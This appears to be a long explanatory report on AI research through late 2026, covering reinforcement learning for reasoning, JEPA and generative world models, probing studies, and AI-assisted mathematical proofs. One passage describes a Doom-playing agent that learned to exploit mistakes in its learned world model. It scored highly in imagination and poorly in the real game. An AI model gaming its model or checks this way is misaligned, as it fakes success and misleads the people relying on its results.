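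One possible cause is that DeepSeek's scoring formula provides no signal on problems where every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning. Self-play in Go avoids this because each side wins about half the games against an equal opponent. The paper argues that carefully ordered training problems can help language models solve problems that their base models could not.

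Other researchers found new abilities by training for longer. In 2025 a team at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 training steps on a mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles, and reported that it could solve some problems that the base model never solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving simple skills and combining them. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will find the solution 36% of the time, which for practical purposes is a new ability even though no single step is new.

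The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce any correct solution, and they set a realistic limit of up to 1,024 attempts. If unlimited attempts were allowed, even AlphaZero would count as having learned nothing new, because a random player would eventually play all its best games.

Still, most controlled tests from 2026 found that reinforcement learning mainly made language models more reliable. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught small models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way. Reinforcement learning helped models with one strategy solve somewhat longer problems, but they stopped improving at about 50% to 60% accuracy. Models that knew both strategies learned which one suited each problem and did better. No model invented a strategy it lacked. *What Does an LLM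 Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though longer training seemed to improve reasoning modestly.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning to the reasoning models they started from. The trained models often scored higher because they finished before reaching a length limit, and the original models closed most of that gap when the limit was raised. When both had enough room, the trained models were right more often. On any test set, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only the original could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in eight attempts, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled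 again or read the solutions. But all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of a base model's answer has to change to match the gains from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model answer again, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions or roughly 250 tokens per answer, raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Only making it begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

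The combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The base model evidently had useful variety that training had reduced. But Zhang and colleagues could not get the same improvement by simply making the base model's likely answers even more likely. That helped a little on easier problems but did not help consistently on the AIME. Choosing the right 250 tokens therefore required information that the base model did not readily provide.

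A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a compromise that fits most of these results, in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may add new abilities at the edge of what it can do. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading labs can run, so they can't rule out larger effects in the labs' best models. Some of those models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but their developers have not published the comparisons that would show how much each stage of training contributed.

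### DeepMind's bet in two versions

The strong form of DeepMind's bet is that an agent could reach general intelligence without human data. AlphaZero and MuZero support this for games, where an agent can practise millions of times and get a clear result each time. No experiment has shown the same for language or everyday knowledge. AlphaStar, AlphaProof and R1-Zero all started from human examples or text. The game programs also did not gain the broad knowledge that *Reward is enough* would suggest, though Go and Atari are much simpler than the natural world that its argument assumes. David Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to continue this line of work.

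The weaker claim is that reinforcement learning is necessary for reaching AGI, alongside learning from human data. The AIME results make this plausible. Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes reliable, that reliability matters a great deal for AGI. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful if a program can pick out the right answer, but nobody could trust it to run a long project. Models can also acquire reasoning by copying a stronger model, as those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did, but R1 itself needed reinforcement learning.

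So far, the evidence that reinforcement learning helps is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. It is much weaker for writing and other work in which people disagree about what a good result is. These experiments do not prove that reinforcement learning is necessary, since better pretraining might eventually produce the same reliability.

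## Experiments on world models

MuZero learned to predict only what helped it score, so it needed a reward from the start. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world behaves first, mostly by watching it, and then use that knowledge for whatever goal someone gives them. Researchers at Meta and several universities have tested his design, JEPA, mostly on tasks in which a real or simulated robot arm moves an object a short distance.

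### How a JEPA learns

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a training step that works roughly like this:

1. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into codes, which are lists of numbers that summarise them.
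3. A second encoder turns the full clip, including the hidden blocks, into codes.
4. Another network, the predictor, takes the codes of the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones, and predicts the codes of the hidden blocks.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring these predictions closer to the second encoder's codes.

Since the target is a code and not a picture, the encoders can leave out unpredictable detail, as LeCun intended.

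The same freedom lets the model eliminate its error without learning anything about video. If the encoders give every block the same code, such as a list of zeros, the predictor can always be correct by outputting zeros. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial form, in which the codes vary in only a few of the many ways they could. A language model can't eliminate its error this way because its target is real text, which training can't change.

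V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating the second encoder slowly. That encoder's parameters are a running average of the first encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. At each step, the second encoder might keep 99.9% of its old values and take 0.1% from the first. This makes it hard for the first encoder to shift the target towards an easy answer. The method works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. Balestriero and LeCun compare the usual safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and call JEPA training "brittle".

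Balestriero and LeCun's own method, LeJEPA, requires the codes for a batch of examples to form a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. To check this, the program draws random lines through the cloud, projects the codes onto each line, and measures how far their distribution is from a standard bell curve. Identical codes would all land on one point and get a heavy penalty. Balestriero and LeCun proved that this shape is the best one when nobody knows what the codes will be used for. They also trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters this way without the older safeguards.

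### Planning as a search

A model that fills in hidden parts of a video can't yet plan, because it hasn't learned what an action does. Assran and colleagues therefore froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on videos of a robot arm and records of its gripper's position. The new predictor uses the encoding of the current camera image and a movement of the gripper to predict the encoding of the next image.

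To set a task, a person provides a picture of the goal. The program then looks for actions with the lowest cost:

cost = |P(z, a) − g|

where z is the code of the current image, a is a candidate sequence of actions, P(z, a) is the code that the model predicts after those actions, and g is the code of the goal picture. The search begins with random movements. The program predicts the result of each, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, draws new candidates similar to those, and repeats. If movements to the right do best in the first round, most candidates in the second will go right. The robot carries out the first action of the winning plan, takes another picture, and searches again, so that it can correct a bad prediction before making the next move.

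### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, but its robot predictor needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in those recordings, without extra training or rewards. They compared it with Octo, a program that imitates recorded actions. Octo had already trained on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. Each program attempted each task 10 times in each lab.

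| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the first task includes the second, so the exact success rates must depend heavily on how each trial was set up. But its lead over Octo is too large and consistent to be chance.

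In one of the labs, the team also planned the robot's actions with Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker Nvidia. They used Cosmos to predict what the camera would see and chose actions with the same kind of search. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though the search with V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot reached the right position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2, it completed the task in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box.

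This shows that planning by generating video was very slow. It is weaker evidence that Cosmos had learned less about physics, because Cosmos evaluated far fewer candidates and V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos for the test. They knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the program moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did the higher-level planning, which LeCun has said nobody knows how to make AI do. Assran and colleagues also found that as the model planned further ahead, its predictions became less accurate and the number of possible plans grew exponentially.

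Scaling helped V-JEPA 2, as it helps language models. Its average accuracy on six image and video classification tests rose from 84.2% to 88.2% with the combination of more video, a larger encoder, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips. On a test of predicting what a cook would do one second later, its score rose from 32.7 to 38.0 as the encoder grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, and a higher-resolution version scored 39.7. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters in total, scored 27.6.

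### LeWorldModel and its weaknesses

LeWorldModel applies LeJEPA's constraint to planning. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, without a slowly updated second encoder. Training reduces the sum

prediction error + λ × distance from the bell-shaped cloud

where λ sets how strictly the model must obey the constraint. The closest earlier method had six such weights to tune. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, and one GPU can train it in a few hours. Because it summarises each frame in just 192 numbers, it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large image network that had already been trained.

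Maes and colleagues also measured the model's surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what happened next. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. Developmental psychologists use a similar method with babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible.

Two months later, many of the same researchers published a less favorable result in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), which introduced a common test for world models. Until then, researchers had mostly evaluated these models with their own separate code. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a program pushes a block into a target position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time and a simple imitation program with no world model 75%. But when a simulated arm had to move a cube, the imitation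 program succeeded 84% of the time and LeWorldModel 72%, even though LeWorldModel had trained on similar tasks.

The researchers then changed how Push-T looked. The table shows the success rates of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier JEPA.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
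| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The rates without any change are much lower than in the first test, presumably because the starting positions and goals were harder. Changing the background colour made nearly all of LeWorldModel's plans fail, even though the colour has no effect on how a block moves. The model's mild surprise at a colour change in the earlier test was a poor guide to whether it could still plan after one.

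Failed plans also had about the same prediction errors as successful ones, so a robot's operator couldn't use the error to tell which plans to trust. Maes and colleagues conclude that current world models remain brittle outside their training data, and think the remedy may require both new designs and larger scale. The image networks in LeWorldModel and PLDM were trained only on recordings of Push-T, so more varied images might help. But DINO-WM's image network had already been trained on about 124 million varied images, and the model's success rate still halved when the background changed colour.

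### A proof about LeJEPA

The other result from May 2026 is a proof. Camera images usually reflect a few quantities that matter, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) gave conditions under which LeJEPA's codes must recover such quantities, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*

They assume that the quantities vary independently, that each follows a bell curve, and that each drifts randomly from one frame to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between a quantity's values in successive frames. A number in the code might be proportional to the hidden quantities, or it might mix in distortions such as their squares and cubes. The correlation between its values in successive frames is then

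w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where w₁ is the undistorted share of the number's variation, w₂ and w₃ are the shares from squares and cubes, and all the shares add up to 1. If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted number has a correlation of 0.9, a pure square 0.81 and a pure cube 0.73. The code that is easiest to predict is therefore the undistorted one, and training looks for exactly that. The best possible encoder recovers the true quantities, except that it may rotate or mirror the whole set.

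Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds of this general kind, only those whose quantities follow a bell curve give the guarantee. They further proved that a planner using such codes finds the same plans as one using the true quantities, provided its cost function doesn't depend on rotation. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard results as given. The theorems assume ideal training with unlimited data, and they cover the encoder but not how a model learns the effects of actions.

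An experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm shows how much the assumptions matter. When the arm's positions followed the assumed random pattern, the codes recovered the joint angles with a score of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from recordings of an agent moving the arm towards targets, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. An agent with a purpose breaks the assumptions because it visits only some positions and moves between them in regular ways. This complicates LeCun's plan, because much ordinary video shows people and animals moving for a purpose. But a model can still plan usefully without meeting the assumptions. LeWorldModel learned Push-T from expert demonstrations, which probably break them too, and still succeeded 94% of the time.

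### LeWAM

LeWorldModel begins each search with random actions, most of which are useless when a task requires a firm grip or a precise fit. LeWAM (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), a model with about 17 million parameters, also learns to imitate the actions in its training recordings and uses these imitated actions as its first candidates. It then calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted distance from the goal, and adjusts the plan accordingly.

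In ten simulated environments, LeWAM reached its goals 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The gains were largest on tasks involving a lot of contact between objects, where average success rose from 28.6% to 89.7%. For goals 100 steps away, success on four tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. LeWAM also planned about 32 times faster.

Much of this success came from imitation. On four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time when it carried out the imitated actions without planning. In Push-T, searching with the world model raised the success rate by 14.7 percentage points. The effects of imitation and the world model are hard to separate completely because the two share an encoder that learned from both.

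Fu and colleagues also tried LeWAM on a physical robot, without the planning step. It succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts at three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger model that combines vision, language and action. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. LeWAM needed about a thirteenth as much computation as π0.5 to produce each set of actions, but no less than Diffusion Policy. The experiment shows that a JEPA trained from scratch can control a real robot about as well as standard methods, but it didn't test whether planning with a world model would improve the results.

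### Worlds that a person can see

Other researchers build world models that generate pictures of what they predict. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published an influential example in 2018. One network compressed each frame of a game into a few dozen numbers, a second predicted the next set of numbers, and a tiny third network chose the actions. They trained the third network to dodge fireballs in a game based on Doom, using only the model's predictions. It then survived for about 1,100 steps on average in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving it.

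Ha and Schmidhuber also found that when their model made predictions with little randomness, the player learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. It survived for about 2,100 steps in the imagined game but only about 190 in the real one, no better than random play. They reduced the problem by making the predictions more random, so that the player couldn't rely on a particular mistake. Any system that searches for good actions inside a learned model, including a JEPA, may find the model's errors instead.

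Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach into Dreamer, partly at DeepMind. Dreamer also predicts codes, but its training requires the codes to contain enough detail to redraw the picture and predict the reward. An agent then practises on short imagined sequences. The third version, from 2023, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Collecting diamonds in the game Minecraft involves gathering wood, making tools and mining iron, and this version was the first program to do it without human examples. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned only from recordings of play and practised inside its world model without entering the game. It found diamonds in 0.7% of its attempts, each of which could take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

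DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description. A user can move through it in real time, at 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes. If a user looks away from a wall and back, a mark painted on it is usually still there. DeepMind wants to train agents in such worlds, which would give it an almost unlimited supply of environments for the approach it originally bet on, and it showed an existing game-playing agent pursuing goals in them. The announcement relied mostly on demonstrations. DeepMind acknowledged that agents could take only a limited range of actions and that the model struggled to simulate several agents at once.

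### Does predicting the picture waste effort?

LeCun thinks this whole approach is mistaken. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail".

Some tests support him. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and checked whether the impossible one produced the larger prediction error. Models that predicted codes often passed, while a model that predicted pixels scored closer to chance, according to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026). *WorldBench* (2026) found that video generators, including Cosmos, could make a thrown ball follow a believable curve but gave it the wrong acceleration.

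Generators also have trouble depicting failed actions. In *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, O'Shei (2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives world models the starting image and the actions from real robot recordings. In one recording the gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed it lifting the fruit. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object. On another measure, its score fell from 54 in the first 30 seconds to 27 over whole recordings. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell only from 74 to 63, so such a steep decline isn't inevitable.

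O'Shei blames the mistake on training data in which most grasps succeed. If so, a JEPA trained on the same recordings would probably make the same mistake in its codes, where nobody would see it. V-JEPA 2's robot recordings included failures as well as successes.

The main reply to LeCun is that a generator can contain more physical information than its videos show. Researchers test this with a probe, a small network trained to read a particular fact from a larger network's internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes to detect impossible events in IntPhys 2, a hard set of realistic videos. Three video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders, though every model scored only about 55% to 68%. Probes on the compressed images that entered the generators did no better than chance, so the useful information came from the generators' own processing.

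Other comparisons are also close. On the original, easier IntPhys, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) cites best results of 87.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4% for a version of Cosmos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared V-JEPA models with a video generator and with VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels. On one set of videos, simple probes did badly on all the models, but probes that could combine information across time did much better. For V-JEPA, the share of video pairs judged correctly rose from under 50% to over 93%.

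A powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself, however, and its success doesn't prove that the larger network uses the information. Balestriero and LeCun also acknowledge that predicting pictures prevents collapse without any special constraint. LeCun's objection is therefore convincing on planning speed, where V-JEPA 2 was far faster than Cosmos, but the tests from 2026 give much less support to the idea that generators fail to learn physics.

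### What language models learn unaided

LeCun's case against language models depends partly on whether they can form a world model without one being designed into them. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, says the term "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model must represent.

A board game makes the question more precise because the state of the world is just the position of the pieces. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no information about the rules or the board, and trained it to predict the next move. Only 0.01%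 of its predictions were illegal. The researchers also left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, then tested the network on those games. It did nearly as well, so it had not simply memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a network with random parameters. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they changed its activity so that a probe would read one disc as having the other colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Judged against that board, the average number of wrong moves per position fell from about 2.7 to 0.1. The method worked even for positions that could never occur in a legal game.

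In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes could recover the board from Othello-GPT if they were trained to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. The first researchers had not expected the model to represent the board this way.

Othello-GPT is a clear case of a network forming a model of something it was never shown, the Othello board, just by predicting sequences of moves. But the board has only 64 squares, and the list of moves determines the position exactly. Text about the physical world is much less complete. For example, text about kitchens leaves out most of what is in a kitchen.

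In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a less tidy world, the streets of New York. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi journeys. One network, trained on the shortest routes, almost always found a valid route, and nearly all the turns it proposed were possible, so a driver using it might reasonably conclude that it had learned the map.

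The researchers then checked whether the network behaved consistently. For example, two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same next turns. The network often failed such tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that its answers implied, the map had streets in impossible directions and links that jumped over other roads. The network also handled detours poorly. When the researchers forced it to take a different legal turn 1% of the time, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 67%.

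A network trained on random journeys through the city handled detours much better. In the same study, a network trained on random Othello games formed a far more consistent model than one trained on games by strong players. Random journeys and random games cover many situations that a good driver or player would avoid.

In another test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula differed from Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues got closer to Newton's law by changing the design, for example by letting the network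 see only the most recent positions. The earlier failure evidently came partly from how Vafa's team had set up the transformer.

These were all small networks built for a single subject, and they show what can happen when a network learns to predict sequences, not what the leading language models have learned. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) tested general models that accept both images and text, separating how well they perceive a scene from how well they predict what happens next. The models did little better than chance at distinguishing paths of motion, and some tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. Those models are now well over a year old, so newer ones may not have these exact failures. The test still shows that a model can write fluently about motion while misjudging it in a picture.

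### LeCun's two claims

The evidence that world models help machines act is strong in games and simulations. On physical robots, it rests mainly on V-JEPA 2, which beat an imitation program that had trained on many more robot recordings. LeWAM's result in Push-T is also useful because it compares one system with and without planning. Neither result shows that JEPA is the best way to build a world model. Dreamer learned to find diamonds with a model that reconstructs the image, and MuZero mastered Go with one that predicts only what matters for winning. Clearing a dinner table, LeCun's example, would take far longer than the robot tasks and would require planning at several levels, which researchers did for V-JEPA 2.

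His claim that language models can't get there has less support. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the idea that predicting a sequence can never produce a world model. The taxi study shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good one, so a model's answers on familiar tasks aren't enough to judge it. But the JEPA experiments had a similar problem. Changing the background ruined LeWorldModel's plans, much as detours ruined the taxi network's routes.

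Training data from goal-directed behavior may explain part of both failures. The taxi network did worse when trained on shortest routes than on random ones, and LeJEPA did worse at recovering joint angles from an agent's deliberate movements than from random positions. In both cases, people or programs with a goal had skipped situations that would have revealed how the rest of the world works. If so, more varied data could help language models as well as JEPAs. An agent could collect that data by trying things for itself, as DeepMind's founders expected.

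A fairer comparison would train a JEPA, a video generator and a language model with the same computing power on recordings of the same events, then test all three on unfamiliar tasks. None of these experiments did that. The JEPAs that planned robot actions also had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. These models' weaknesses therefore don't rule out LeCun's route, any more than the taxi network's mistakes rule out OpenAI's.

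## What the deployed systems show

The leading AI companies now combine predicting text with learning by trial and error. They pretrain a large model, mostly on text that people wrote, and then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematical proof, where a computer can check the result. Transformer credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and operating a computer. Most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

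The companies publish system cards on how they trained and tested their models, and these describe the same two stages, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5 (2025) that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lists pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) describes a transformer trained further by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and proofs. Meta also trained Llama 4 with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The cards confirm that the labs' methods have converged, but they don't show how much computing power went into each stage.

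None of these models has the separate world model for planning that LeCun's design includes. Whatever they have learned about how the world works is in the same network that predicts the next token.

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and an OpenAI model second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models, while Meta's Muse has only partly caught up. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, a fourth company, to keep scaling language models.

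### Hundreds of open problems

Some critics think such systems can only rearrange what people already know. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain. Cao argues that because a model's parameters are fixed after training, it can recombine what it has stored but can't come up with truly new ideas by itself.

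Mathematics is a good test of this claim. Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it, and a computer can often check the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

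On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. People contributed very little to most of the individual results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of its chatbot.

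About 45% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. This small number covers only the first day, and experts can't carefully read hundreds of papers in a day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

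The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates that count by 130. If the hypothesis is true, such errors grow only about as fast as the square root of the upper limit of the count. Thousands of published results rely on the assumption that it is true.

In October, OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It also limits the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number, but less tightly than the full hypothesis would. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

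On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge generated it with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper explaining the argument.

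A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

1. Experts had already confirmed that the library's formal statement of the hypothesis was correct.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly the library's statement, since a long program could otherwise prove something subtly different.
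4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

One of these checkers took less than half an hour, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two others come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He started from Stepanov's method, which had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting by using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations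 that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but judges that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Alpöge is the main source for how he and Claude divided the work, and his employer sells Claude and had listed its shares on the stock market a day earlier. He says the cynical interpretation of the timing is false. His interest is a reason to be careful about who deserves the credit, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

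### Were the ideas new?

These results refute the strong claim that a language model can't find anything beyond what people have written. But they are consistent with Cao's weaker claim about truly new concepts, because a model could prove a new theorem by combining old ideas in a way nobody had tried.

Several of the proofs rely heavily on earlier work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also released a stronger solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which they had produced with heavy use of AI. Tao says its strategy was one of those that experts expected to work. On a very early reading, he says, the Riemann proof appears to use the full power of modern developments in two large areas of mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers said the disproof of Erdős's conjecture also used difficult mathematics by humans, but he did not think any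 human should get credit for the solution itself.

Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this doesn't separate them from the machines. A fairer test is whether a proof contains an idea that experts would call new once they understood it. Williams reports that Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If Tao was right, Alpöge's 17 million lines contain one or the other. Nobody can yet say which, because nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof when he released it. He decided not to publish a draft in ordinary prose after it passed 250,000 pages.

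Cao's claim is also hard to test outside mathematics. The magazine Transformer describes an engineer who asked Unreasonable Labs' system, which combines a language model with symbolic reasoning, for a sheet that was strong, light and flexible. The system suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. The magazine's journalists then got a similar design from an ordinary language model, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

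De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that Alpöge's code is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By their definition, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven, although OpenAI's weaker result probably has a proof, since experts have worked through it. Their argument is about what mathematics is for. Lean has settled the separate question of whether a machine can establish a truth that people could not.

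The results also fit Silver and Sutton's argument that imitation alone can't take a system past human knowledge, because the leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning. The 2026 mathematics results support combining OpenAI's and DeepMind's routes, but they don't show how much each contributed without figures for the same models before reinforcement learning.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

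LeCun's argument about compounding errors implies that language models will fail at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known way of measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. Its researchers ask skilled people to do software tasks, record how long they take, and give the same tasks to AI agents. They then fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length means the time a person takes, and the agent may be much faster.

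*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) put this length at about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later METR estimated more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By December 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

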